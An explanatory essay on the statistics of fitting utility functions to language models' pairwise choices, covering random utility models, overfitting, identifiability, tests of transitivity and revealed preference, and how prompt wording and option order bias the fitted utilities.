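# Overfitting and identifiability in fitting utility functions to AI behaviour

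## What it means to fit a utility function to an AI model's choices

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Economists and decision theorists use these functions to describe the choices of people and firms, and AI researchers have recently begun to apply them to large language models. The AI researchers describe two outcomes to a model, ask which it prefers, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and then look for the set of numbers that best fits the answers. Much of the later work follows the approach in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025).

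Fitted utilities matter because people cite them as evidence about what AI models value. If the utilities partly reflect the fitting procedure, the conclusions drawn from them do too. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, describe how researchers can read a coherent ranking of morally loaded outcomes as a sign of latent values or goals. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, name claims about AI welfare as another use of the utilities.

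In this work, "model" can mean either the AI model, which produces the answers, or the utility model, which is the statistical description that researchers fit to those answers.

### Preferences, rankings and sizes

Suppose an AI model must choose among receiving a kayak, a horse and a coffee mug. Saying that it prefers the kayak to the mug means that it is disposed to pick the kayak over the mug. Wang and colleagues use "prefer" in the same way, so they can leave aside whether AI models are conscious or feel pleasure.

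Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences observes that people often lack complete preferences in everyday life and do not need them. Someone who wants the best of five objects can pick it without ranking the other four. An AI model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot decline, so it gives an answer for every pair, whether or not the answer reflects a preference.

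Preferences are transitive if a chooser who prefers the horse to the kayak and the kayak to the mug also prefers the horse to the mug. If the chooser instead picks the mug over the horse, the preferences form a cycle. No numbers can represent a cycle, because the horse would need a higher number than the kayak, the kayak than the mug, and the mug than the horse.

A utility function can always represent complete and transitive preferences over a finite list of options. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives the standard condition for a strict ranking, which is that U(i) > U(j) exactly when the chooser prefers i to j. Such a function is ordinal, which means it represents only the ranking. If a chooser prefers a horse to a kayak and a kayak to a mug, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1. Mazeika and colleagues include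 this in their definition, in which a utility function is "unique up to monotonic transformations", so any renumbering that keeps the order is equally correct.

Cardinal utility also gives meaning to the size of the gaps between options, which a ranking alone can't do. Some economists of the 1930s wanted to drop it altogether. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Ramsey in 1926 and von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944 found formal ways to represent magnitudes of preference. The classical method uses gambles. Suppose the AI model is indifferent between a kayak for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the horse and a 30% chance of the mug. If it values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of the prizes (the expected utility rule), the kayak's utility must be 70% of the way from the mug's to the horse's. The utilities of the mug, kayak and horse could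 then be 0, 0.7 and 1, or 10, 24 and 30. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) states that, under expected utility, two cardinal representations of the same preferences differ only by a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every number by the same positive factor and then adds the same constant.

A utility function that represents choices need not describe what produces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cites several philosophers for the point that a chooser can satisfy every axiom while the derived utilities have little to do with her actual desires, although the same note says that inference to the best explanation seems to favour the more literal reading, in which the utilities do reflect her desires. For example, an AI model that always picked the outcome with the longer description would make transitive choices,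 but the utility function fitted to them would measure word count.

Whether a choice has consequences also matters. An AI model that picks the kayak does not receive one, and Mazeika and colleagues work mainly with stated preferences of this kind. Wang and colleagues instead offered AI models two tasks or two questions and had them carry out or answer the one they picked. Terminology is loose, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses "revealed preferences" for the actions an AI model picks in written dilemmas, where the choice has no consequences either. Stated choices may also fail to predict other behaviour. The utilities that Zhou and Ackerman fitted predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, but offering an AI model an outcome it ranked highly did not make it produce better work.

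### Turning answers into numbers

An AI model does not always give the same answer to the same question, so researchers record how often it picks each outcome and fit a random utility model to those frequencies. In a random utility model, the AI picks whichever outcome has the higher utility after random variation is added to the utilities. Two versions are common, and *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) traces them to Thurstone (1927) and to Bradley and Terry (1952).

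In the Bradley–Terry model each outcome x has a score s(x), and the probability that the AI model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(x) − s(y))))

If the kayak has an invented score of 1.0 and the mug 0.2, the gap is 0.8. exp(−0.8) is 0.449, so the probability of choosing the kayak is 1/1.449, or 69%. Equal scores would give 50%. Wang and colleagues report their scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A gap of 600 points means odds of about 32 to 1, which matches the 97% win probability they report.

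The Thurstonian model treats each utility as a normally distributed quantity with a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). If the two utilities vary independently, their difference is normal too, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The AI model picks x whenever that difference is above zero, which happens with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simple variant that fixes every variance at 1, so the denominator is √2. If the kayak has a mean of 1.0 and the mug has a mean of 0.2, then 0.8/√2 is 0.57 and the probability of choosing the kayak is 71%. *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance. If the kayak's variance is 4, the mug's is still 1 and the means are unchanged, then 0.8/√5 is 0.36 and the probability falls to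 64%.

To fit a utility model, a computer searches for the scores, or the means and variances, that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. If the AI model picked the kayak over the mug in 14 answers out of 20, a Bradley–Terry model reproduces that 70% with a gap of 0.85 between the two outcomes, while a Thurstonian model with unit variances needs a gap of 0.74. The size of the gap therefore measures how reliably the AI model picks one outcome over the other, in units that depend on the utility model. Cardinal utility can also be derived from choices between gambles, and the two methods need not agree. Mazeika and colleagues compared them by treating lotteries as outcomes, and found that the fitted utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes in more capable AI models.

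With only one pair of options, some utility gap will always fit the AI model's choices. A utility model's predictions can fail only when pairs share options. Suppose the AI model picks the horse over the kayak 70% of the time, and the kayak over the mug 70% of the time. Bradley–Terry then predicts 84% for the horse over the mug, and the Thurstonian model with equal variances predicts 85%, a difference far too small to detect in twenty answers. If the horse wins only 55% of the time, neither utility model can match all three figures, and the best fit is a compromise. If the Thurstonian variances can differ between options, that model can match both 70% figures and any third figure from just above 70% to almost 100%. The extra parameters allow a closer fit, but they leave fewer predictions that could fail.

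### The protocol of *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues assembled short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as the gift of a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty rates and the grant of Japanese citizenship to some AIs. They used a fixed prompt to present two outcomes at a time as observations about the state of the world, with the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model was told to answer with only the letter A or B. According to the main text, they tested 23 AI models, 18 with open weights and 5 proprietary, but the appendix lists 33 as the set for most of the main experiments.

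The researchers gave the AI model each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0, so that it sampled each word from its predicted probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one. Then they swapped the two options, asked ten more times, and pooled the twenty answers into one percentage. They did this because AI models sometimes favour one letter regardless of which option it labels. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, and pooling turns those answers into 50–50. Twenty answers still give only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 70% and the answers are independent, the standard error is about ten percentage points.

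Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs. The researchers used an adaptive procedure to choose a small part of them to ask about, then fitted the Thurstonian model to the results. They measured fit by accuracy, which is how often the outcome with the higher fitted mean is also the one that the AI model picked more often. This measure reduces every percentage to a winner and a loser, so it tests the ranking but not the sizes of the gaps between fitted means.

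The main claim is that the fit improves with scale, measured here by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The fit's accuracy correlates with that score at 0.76. Cycles also become rarer, and in the largest AI models fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples of outcomes form one. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. Many of the AI models they tested are different sizes from the same family, including seven from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series listed in the appendix, so the trend rests on fewer independent cases than the number of models suggests. Wang and colleagues provide better support for it. They tested twenty AI models from ten providers, up to GPT-5.4, on choices that the models had to act on, and measured capability with a different index. They too found fewer cycles and stronger preferences in the more capable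 models.

A later version appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, and the abstract in the *Utility Engineering* conference record makes the same claims as the original. The protocol is the same as well. What Mazeika and colleagues added is mostly detail that a reader needs in order to judge the fit:

- The main fit uses 8,965 pairs to estimate 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. That is about nine pairs per parameter.
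- The accuracy figures come from held-out data, in this case randomly drawn pairs that the fit did not use.
- A comparison with random answers shows what the procedure yields when there is no preference to find.
- A limitations appendix concedes, among other things, that AI models may assume different starting states of the world, so that utilities from different AI models are not perfectly comparable.

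The later version also makes one bolder claim, that it establishes for the first time that "LLMs have meaningful values in a decision-theoretic sense". If this sense requires only complete and transitive choices, the AI model that always picks the longer description also has meaningful values.

### Overfitting and identifiability

A utility model overfits when it captures accidental features of the sample and so fits that sample better than it predicts new data. Suppose an AI model answers by the equivalent of a fair coin flip, and researchers ask it once to choose between each pair of kayak, horse and mug. Six of the eight equally likely patterns of answers form a consistent ranking. Three times out of four, some utility function therefore reproduces the data perfectly but predicts new answers no better than chance. Collecting more answers for each pair fixes this. After a thousand answers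 per pair, the AI model will have chosen each option close to 50% of the time, so the fitted scores are nearly equal and the utility model correctly predicts roughly even odds for each pair.

The random answers in the NeurIPS version are a full-scale example of the same case. Mazeika and colleagues measure an AI model's average confidence as the share of answers that go to the favoured outcome in each pair, averaged over pairs. For the random answerer it was 58.7%, which looks like mild preferences but is almost exactly what twenty fair coin flips per pair would produce by chance. On held-out pairs, the utilities fitted to the random answers were right 50.3% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, against 92.0% for GPT-4o. Chance cannot explain the order in GPT-4o's choices, but this is a weak test, because any stable rule for ranking outcomes would also do better than chance.

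A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine a single value for it. The Bradley–Terry scores in the earlier example, 1.0 for the kayak and 0.2 for the mug, are not identifiable. If we add 100 to every score in the list, the kayak has 101.0 and the mug 100.2, but the gap is still 0.8, so the predicted probability is still 69%. Both sets of scores would fit a million further comparisons among kayaks, horses and mugs equally well.

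Adding a constant to every utility leaves the ranking unchanged, but it can change whether a fitted utility is positive or negative. A reader may easily take a negative utility to mean that the AI model would rather not have the mug, which the comparisons so far don't show. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) fixes the utility of "no change" at zero. The sign becomes meaningful once the AI model has also compared the mug with no change, because its answer to this new kind of question shows whether it would rather have the mug.

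Testing on held-out choices reveals overfitting, because accidental patterns do not recur in them, but it cannot reveal a lack of identifiability. The scores 1.0 and 0.2 give the same prediction as 101.0 and 100.2 for every possible comparison, so both pairs would have the same accuracy on any held-out choices.

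## Deciding beforehand which choices would count against the utility model

If a utility model could fit any set of answers, a good fit would be no evidence about the AI model. Researchers can check for this before they collect data, because what a utility model can fit depends only on its equations and the questions they plan to ask. They want a utility model with high empirical content, meaning it rules out a large share of the conceivable patterns of choice.

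### Answers that some ranking always fits

Suppose researchers ask an AI model to choose between a horse and a kayak, and between the kayak and a mug, but never between the horse and the mug. Each of the four possible combinations of answers fits some ranking. If the kayak wins both times, the researchers can rank it first and the other two in either order. The answers can rule out every ranking only if the comparisons form a loop, as they would if the researchers also asked about the horse and the mug.

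Comparisons that link all the outcomes without closing a loop form a tree. A tree over N outcomes has N − 1 comparisons, so with the 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used, researchers could ask 499 questions and be sure of a perfect fit whatever the AI model answered. If they recorded percentages instead of single answers, a Bradley–Terry model would still fit perfectly, provided that no percentage was exactly 0 or 100. They could work along the tree and set each new score so that its gap from the previous one matched the recorded percentage.

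Any set of 500 questions must contain at least one loop, and some answers around that loop would form a cycle. A theory's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of questions it can fit whatever the answers are. For rankings of 500 outcomes, it is 499, out of 124,750 possible pairs.

Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, explain the idea with a story about Alice, a theorist, and Bob, a sceptical journal editor. Alice can't change her subject's answers, but she can choose the questions, and she wants a questionnaire for which her theory could explain any set of answers. If it has more questions than the theory's VC dimension, Bob knows that some combination of answers would have refuted the theory. But if the supply of outcomes is unlimited, Alice can always avoid refutation by asking about two new outcomes in each question,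 so that no answer bears on another. Researchers who want to test for consistency therefore have to use the same outcomes in more than one pair.

More flexible theories take more choices to refute. Basu and Echenique compare three theories of how people choose when they do not know which of several states of the world will occur. With ten states, 11 choices are enough to make it possible to refute expected utility. Choquet expected utility, which replaces probabilities with weights that need not add up as probabilities do, requires more than 250 choices with ten states and more than 180,000 with twenty. Max–min expected utility assumes that the chooser holds several probability distributions and judges each option by the worst of them. With three or more states, no number of choices is enough to make refuting it possible. Economists developed both of the more flexible theories to accommodate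 choices that expected utility could not explain.

The VC dimension also governs overfitting. If d is the VC dimension, the number of randomly drawn comparisons that researchers need in order to predict all but a share ε of new choices, with probability 1 − δ, grows in proportion to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

according to a result that Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, cite. It fits an earlier theorem by Kalai (2003), in *Learnability and rationality of choice*, that rational choice among N alternatives is learnable from a number of examples proportional to N. For 500 outcomes, with ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 10,000 comparisons, up to a constant factor. The 8,965 pairs that Mazeika and colleagues used are of the same order. But the guarantee assumes that the AI model follows some ranking without error and that the pairs are a random draw, whereas their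 procedure favours pairs with similar fitted means.

Assumptions about the form of the utility function lower the VC dimension. Chase and Prasad study choices between payment plans over T periods. If the chooser may weight each period in any way, the dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1. If the weights must follow exponential or hyperbolic discounting, the dimension grows only with the logarithm of T, so a modest number of choices can refute the theory.

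The first 499 answers do not necessarily settle all the others. For example, an AI model that prefers the kayak to both the horse and the mug could still rank those two either way. There are about 10^1,134 ways to rank 500 outcomes and about 10^37,553 ways to answer all the pairs, so almost none of the possible sets of answers fit a strict ranking. No AI model of any size is likely to pass so strict a test. Researchers therefore have to decide how many violations to accept, and to do that they need to know how many they would see by chance.

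### What coin flips would produce

There are n! rankings of n outcomes and 2^(n(n−1)/2) ways to answer every pair once. Dividing the first number by the second gives the chance that coin flips happen to be transitive:

| Outcomes | Pairs | Chance that coin flips form a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 11.7% |
| 10 | 45 | about 1 in 10 million |

A researcher who can ask only 45 questions should therefore ask about every pair among ten outcomes. If the 45 pairs were drawn at random from 500 outcomes, they would almost never form a loop, so even random choices would pass nearly every time.

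A triad is a set of three outcomes with every pair answered. If choices were random, 25% of triads would be cyclic, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report a rate below 1% for their largest AI models. The appendix they cite for the sampling procedure does not describe it. How they counted ties matters because twenty coin flips split 10–10 about 18% of the time. If a triad with a tie never counts as a cycle, the chance rate falls from 25% to 14%, which is still far above the reported rate.

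A cycle rate below 1% is still compatible with very coarse preferences. An AI model could sort the 500 outcomes into five tiers of a hundred, always prefer the higher tier, and flip a coin between outcomes in the same tier. It could produce a cycle only when all three outcomes came from one tier, because an outcome from another tier would either beat both of the others or lose to both. That happens in 3.9% of triads, and a quarter of those would be cyclic, so the overall cycle rate would be 0.98%. A utility function fitted to this AI model would predict about 90% of held-out choices, close to the 92.0% that Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o. GPT-4o may well have finer preferences than this, but neither the cycle rate nor the accuracy shows that it does.

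A better test would focus on triads of outcomes with similar fitted utilities. For the five-tier AI model, the cycle rate within a tier would rise to 25%. If the researchers set the rule for choosing these triads before seeing the answers, they cannot pick the ones that happen to look orderly.

How to check for cycles also depends on whether researchers have asked about every pair. If they have, checking triads is enough, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. If they have asked about only a sample, a cycle may run through four or more outcomes without appearing in any triad. With 500 outcomes and 8,965 pairs drawn at random, only about 7,700 of the 20.7 million triads would have answers for all three pairs.

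### What each random utility model forbids

A random utility model restricts the choice percentages it can predict. Suppose the AI model picks the horse over the kayak at least half the time, and the kayak over the mug at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that it also pick the horse over the mug at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires this third percentage to be at least as large as the larger of the first two. The Bradley–Terry model and the Thurstonian model with equal variances satisfy both conditions and are stricter, because in each model the first two percentages determine the third.

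The Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each outcome can break the strong condition. Let the horse, kayak and mug have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 5. The predicted percentages are then:

- horse over kayak: Φ(1/√0.02) = Φ(7.07), which is almost 100%
- kayak over mug: Φ(1/√25.01) = Φ(0.20), which is 58%
- horse over mug: Φ(2/√25.01) = Φ(0.40), which is 66%

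Strong stochastic transitivity would require almost 100% in the last line. An AI model could answer like this if the mug's description were vague enough for the model to interpret it as a different mug each time.

This utility model always satisfies the weak condition, however large the variances, because the outcome with the higher mean wins more than half the time and means cannot form a cycle. The horse must also beat the mug at least as often as the smaller of the first two percentages. The gap between the horse's mean and the mug's is the sum of the other two gaps, while the standard deviation of the difference, √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)), is at most the sum of the other two standard deviations. The ratio of gap to standard deviation, which determines how often one outcome beats another, therefore cannot be lower for the horse and mug than for both of the other pairs.

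Some researchers have tested whether language models' choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. A violation counts against the Bradley–Terry model but not against the utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

A mixture model can violate even the weak condition. Suppose the AI model draws one of three rankings at random each time it answers: horse, kayak, mug; kayak, mug, horse; or mug, horse, kayak. It then picks the horse over the kayak, the kayak over the mug, and the mug over the horse, each two times out of three. These majority preferences form a cycle, even though every answer comes from a proper ranking.

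Mixtures must still obey the triangle inequalities. A ranking that puts the horse above the mug must put the horse above the kayak or the kayak above the mug, or both, so

P(horse over mug) ≤ P(horse over kayak) + P(kayak over mug)

and the same holds for every other ordering of the three. It follows that the percentages around a loop must add up to between 100 and 200. A cycle of 67%, 67% and 67% just passes, but one of 70%, 70% and 70% does not, and no mixture of rankings could produce it. Random utility models of every kind are mixtures of rankings, since each draw of the utilities puts the outcomes in some order, so such a cycle would count against all of them at once.

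For three outcomes it is possible to work out how much each restriction excludes, if every trio of percentages counts equally:

| Utility model or condition | What it requires of three outcomes | Share of trios ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, or Thurstonian with equal variances | one exact value for the third percentage | practically 100% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | third at least as high as the larger of the other two | 75% |
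| Thurstonian with unequal variances | third above the smaller of the other two | 50% |
| Mixture of rankings | triangle inequalities | 33% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | no cycle of majorities | 25% |

These shares assume the researchers know the true percentages. Twenty answers per pair give only rough estimates, so in practice Bradley–Terry rules out much less than the table suggests.

A model also becomes harder to refute when researchers record only which outcome won each pair. Salant (2007), in *On the learnability of majority rule*, studies committees in which each member ranks the options and a majority vote decides each pair. He notes that the same mathematics covers a single chooser with several criteria, and it also covers a mixture of rankings. A large enough committee can produce any pattern of majorities, a result Salant credits to McGarvey. So if a study keeps the winners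 and discards the percentages, a mixture of enough rankings can fit any possible data.

Small committees are more predictable. Salant proves that an observer can learn to predict most choices of a three-member committee from a number of examples proportional to the number of alternatives, just as for a single ranking. But the observer can't be sure that the committee's choices are transitive without seeing every pair. In Salant's example, there are five alternatives, numbered 1 to 5, and a committee has always picked the lower number in nine of the ten pairs. Only the choice between 1 and 5 is unknown. Three members with suitable rankings could agree with all nine choices and still pick 5 over 1.

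The utility model therefore needs limits on how many rankings it can use and how freely it can switch between them. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler consider a chooser who applies different rankings to different sets of options, perhaps because the set itself conveys information. When every choice is between two options, two opposite rankings can explain any choice, because whichever option the AI model picks is ranked higher in one of them. Inferring rewards from behaviour has a similar problem, since a reward that is the same for every action makes any behaviour optimal.

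### Choices from budgets

Economists have a longer tradition of testing choices from budgets, where the chooser divides money among goods at given prices. Suppose an AI model must spend exactly $12 on tea and coffee. On Monday tea costs $1 a packet and coffee $2, and the model buys 2 packets of tea and 5 of coffee. On Tuesday tea costs $2 and coffee $1, and it buys 5 of tea and 2 of coffee. Each day's purchase would have cost only $9 at the other day's prices. So on each day the model could have bought what it chose on the other day and spent the remaining $3 on more tea or coffee. No utility function that increases with both goods can explain both choices.

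A chosen bundle is revealed preferred to any bundle that the chooser could have afforded at the time. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, forbids a chain of such preferences from returning to its starting point if at least one of the rejected bundles would have left money over. By Afriat's theorem, choices satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function would lead to them. The theorem also gives a way to check. It asks for a utility U and a positive number λ for each choice, such that for any two choices i and j

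U(i) ≤ U(j) + λ(j) × (cost of bundle i at j's prices − cost of bundle j at j's prices)

The inequalities for the tea and coffee are U(Monday) ≤ U(Tuesday) − 3λ(Tuesday) and U(Tuesday) ≤ U(Monday) − 3λ(Monday). Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so no solution exists.

If the AI model had passed, the result would have been weak evidence for the utility model. Its choices could violate GARP only if it bought fewer than 4 packets of tea on Monday and fewer than 4 packets of coffee on Tuesday. Each condition covers a third of the ways to spend that day's $12 (fractions of a packet allowed), so a chooser who spent at random would violate GARP one time in nine and pass 89% of the time.

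In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by the chance that random choices fail it. Reinhard Selten's 1991 measure, the area, is the share of all possible choices that satisfy the theory, so here the power is 11% and the area is 89%. Selten subtracted the area from the observed pass rate, so even a perfectly consistent chooser scores only 11 points out of 100. Adding budgets raises the power quickly. If the AI model faces each day's prices twelve times, a random chooser passes only by making no troublesome purchase under at least one of the two sets of prices, which has a probability of 2 × (2/3)^12 − (2/3)^24, or about 1.5%.

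More goods have the opposite effect. Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, for a fixed number of budgets, the area approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. In their two-budget example, the area is 82% with two goods and about 95% with three. The proof assumes that relative prices stay within fixed bounds and keep varying across goods. It describes the limit as the number of goods grows, so adding a particular good to a given set of budgets could still lower the area.

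A violation requires a cycle of revealed preferences, and any such cycle includes at least one step where goods are more expensive on average, relative to income, than at the next step, yet the next step's bundle would have been affordable. That bundle has to be weighted heavily towards the few goods that are cheap at the earlier prices. Random purchases are often weighted this way when there are two goods, but rarely when there are fifty, because most then spread the money thinly across the goods, just as fifty coin flips rarely come up nearly all heads.

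The effect is large in datasets of ordinary size. Crawford and Tian matched the spread of prices in their simulations to grocery purchases by 2,100 households in Denver. Random choices satisfied GARP more than 90% of the time with ten budgets and at least nine goods, and 95% of the time with fifty budgets and twenty goods. When prices vary less across goods, budgets cross more often, so random choices are more likely to violate GARP. With 25 budgets, halving the spread raised the number of goods needed for random choices to satisfy GARP 90% of the time from 14 to 42.

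Researchers can also make the utility model rule out more choices by adding assumptions. If they sort 24 goods into six groups of four and require the chooser to be consistent within each group and across groups, the area for ten budgets drops from 99.96% to at most 7%. However, a chooser who fails this stricter test may still be maximising a utility function that does not respect the grouping.

Some experimenters choose each new budget so that the subject can just afford the previous bundle, which makes random choices more likely to pass the test. In Crawford and Tian's simulations with ten goods and twenty budgets, random choices passed 97% of the time under this design, compared with 77% when the experimenter drew the budgets independently.

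### GARP tests of language models

Choosers often violate GARP by small amounts, so most studies report a score, usually the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). It measures how far the researchers must shrink the budgets before all violations disappear. A consistent chooser scores 1. In the tea and coffee example, each rejected bundle cost 9/12 of the budget, so the CCEI is 0.75.

In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four domains: risk, time, social preferences and food. According to Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, the average CCEI was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than for human subjects in comparable experiments. The tests used two goods and fairly few budgets.

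Such a score is hard to judge without knowing what a random chooser would get. On the two tea and coffee budgets, random spending has an average CCEI of 0.98, because most random choices pass outright and the rest fail by a moderate amount. A test with two goods and more than a handful of budgets is much harder to pass at random, and Andrews accepts that the experiments had enough power for their purpose. So it is reasonable to conclude that GPT-3.5 was not choosing at random.

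An AI model can still pass GARP by following a simple rule that doesn't weigh one good against the other. One that always spends half its money on each good passes at any prices, because those choices maximise a utility function that multiplies the two quantities together. One that spends everything on the first good listed also passes, as long as the order of the list stays the same. To exclude such rules, researchers have to name them in advance and check whether the AI model's spending differs from what they predict.

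Later studies, which Andrews also summarises, found less consistency under other conditions. Wen (2025) gave AI models a professional persona, such as a biotechnology expert or an economist, and found that they satisfied GARP much less well. Seror (2024) extended the tests to moral choices and found differences between AI models. Andrews suggests fixing one role for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether an AI model should have the same preferences in different roles. Fixing the role makes a violation easier to interpret, but each test then covers only one role.

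Research on people also gives reason for caution about generalising from one kind of choice to another. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 1,055 supermarket customers make 22 investment decisions and compared the results with two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. On all four consistency scores tried, customers who were consistent in the experiment were no more likely to be consistent in the shop. Among another 302 customers, scores on three experimental tasks were moderately correlated. A language model's score on budget questions may likewise depend on the format of the questions, and separate data are needed to test whether it matches the model's other behaviour.

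Andrews wants to use GARP more widely to evaluate AI models and to train them, with 1 − CCEI as a penalty. He points out that Afriat's condition is both necessary and sufficient, so an AI model that passes cannot fail any further test of utility maximisation on the same data. He is right, but almost any choices would pass a test with little power. He also expects GARP to be a more demanding test in richer settings, since AI models can answer many more questions than people can. Crawford and Tian's result implies that these settings should add budgets rather than goods. With two dozen goods and ten budgets, the penalty would be zero for nearly any spending, so it would give training nothing to correct.

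Andrews notes that the CCEI can also equal 1 even though GARP fails, if a revealed preference rests on a bundle that cost exactly the whole budget. He proves that this has zero probability when prices come from continuous distributions and income does not depend on them. Besides having low power, the design that makes each previous bundle just affordable creates these exact ties on purpose, so the CCEI can miss the violations that do occur.

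### Restrictiveness when nothing fits exactly

Selten's area classifies a pattern of choices as either consistent with the theory or not. Random utility models fitted to AI models' choices nearly always get some choice percentages slightly wrong, and a researcher wants to know whether these errors are small compared with those the same utility model would make when fitted to arbitrary data. *How Flexible Is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2026) proposes a measure for this, called restrictiveness.

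To calculate it, researchers generate many random data sets from a class they specify. They fit the utility model to each one and divide its average error by that of a simple baseline, such as predicting 50% for every pair. A result of 0 means the utility model fits every random data set perfectly, and a result of 1 means it does no better than the baseline on average. A separate measure shows how well the utility model fits the real data. The best utility models fit real choices closely and random ones badly.

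A simplified utility model shows how this relates to the tree of 499 questions. Let the probability of picking x over y be 50% plus the difference between two scores, use squared error, and ignore the fact that some predictions may fall below 0% or above 100%. If the invented percentages are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 100, every free score removes the same share of the error on average. With N outcomes and M pairs linking them all, the restrictiveness is

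1 − (N − 1)/M

When the compared pairs form a tree, the number of pairs, M, is one less than the number of outcomes, N, so the restrictiveness is zero. It is 1/3 for all three pairs among three outcomes, and 0.94 for 8,965 pairs among 500 outcomes, which means that fitted scores would remove only about 6% of the error on random percentages. The Thurstonian model with separate variances has no such simple formula, but researchers can estimate its restrictiveness by simulation, using the exact pairs they intend to ask about.

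Researchers should choose the type of invented data as carefully as the utility model. The outcomes in the study by Mazeika and colleagues include receiving $10, receiving $500,000 and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Random percentages would often rank the asteroid above the money, and any sensible set of scores would look impressive by comparison. Researchers could instead require every invented data set to rank such obvious pairs correctly, and build the same rankings into the baseline. The utility model would then get credit only for comparisons whose answers aren't obvious.

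## Collecting choices across many prompts

After deciding which outcomes to compare, researchers choose which pairs to ask about, how to word the question, how to order and label the options, and whether the AI model may answer that it has no preference. Each of these decisions can change the answers. If every prompt has the same form, the utility model cannot separate the effect of that form from the AI model's preferences, and the effect ends up in the fitted utilities.

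### The wording of the question

Mazeika and colleagues ask which of two implied states of the world the AI model would prefer, so the model compares pieces of news rather than actions. News that a hospital has cured a plague patient also implies that someone caught the plague. An AI model could rank it below news that a hospital has mended a broken leg without giving plague patients any less weight. If the prompt asked which of the two patients the hospital should treat, one would have the plague and the other a broken leg whichever the model chose, so that implication would not affect the choice.

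Changing a prompt without changing its meaning can also affect the answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five AI models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose residents had answered the same questions. In another experiment, the models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

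Repeating a prompt does not average out the effect of its wording. Suppose an AI model picks a kayak over a mug 70% of the time on average across all reasonable wordings, with a standard deviation of 15 points between wordings. Twenty answers to one wording then estimate the overall figure with a standard error of 18 points. Spreading the twenty answers over ten wordings reduces the error to 11 points.

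### Which option comes first

Suppose researchers ask three AI models to choose between a kayak and a mug, with each item listed as option A half the time. One model always answers "A", another answers at random, and the third prefers the kayak but also leans strongly towards "A".

| AI model | Picks the kayak when it comes first | Picks the kayak when it comes second | Both orders pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
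| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers the kayak, leans towards "A" | 95% | 21% | 58% |

Pooling erases the difference between the AI model that always answers "A" and the coin flipper, although anyone who knows the order can predict every answer of the former and none of the latter. The remedy is to keep the two orders apart and add an order term α to the Bradley–Terry model:

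P(x over y, when x comes first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(x) − s(y) + α)))

When x comes second, α changes sign, so the log-odds of picking the kayak are the gap plus α in one order and the gap minus α in the other. For the AI model in the last row, they are 3.05 and −1.35. The gap is half their sum, 0.85, and α is half their difference, 2.2. For the coin flipper, both the gap and α are zero. For the AI model that always answers "A", the gap is zero and α has no finite estimate, because any finite α predicts "A" less than 100% of the time.

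Pooling also distorts the sizes of the gaps. The pooled figure of 58% in the last row corresponds to a gap of only 0.32 instead of 0.85. If the same AI model had a gap of 3 between a horse and the mug, the pooled percentage would be 84% and the fitted gap would be 1.68. The true gap for the horse is 3.5 times the one for the kayak, but after pooling it looks more than five times as large. Pooling preserves the direction of each preference, so a study that needs only the ranking is affected less than one that interprets the sizes of the gaps.

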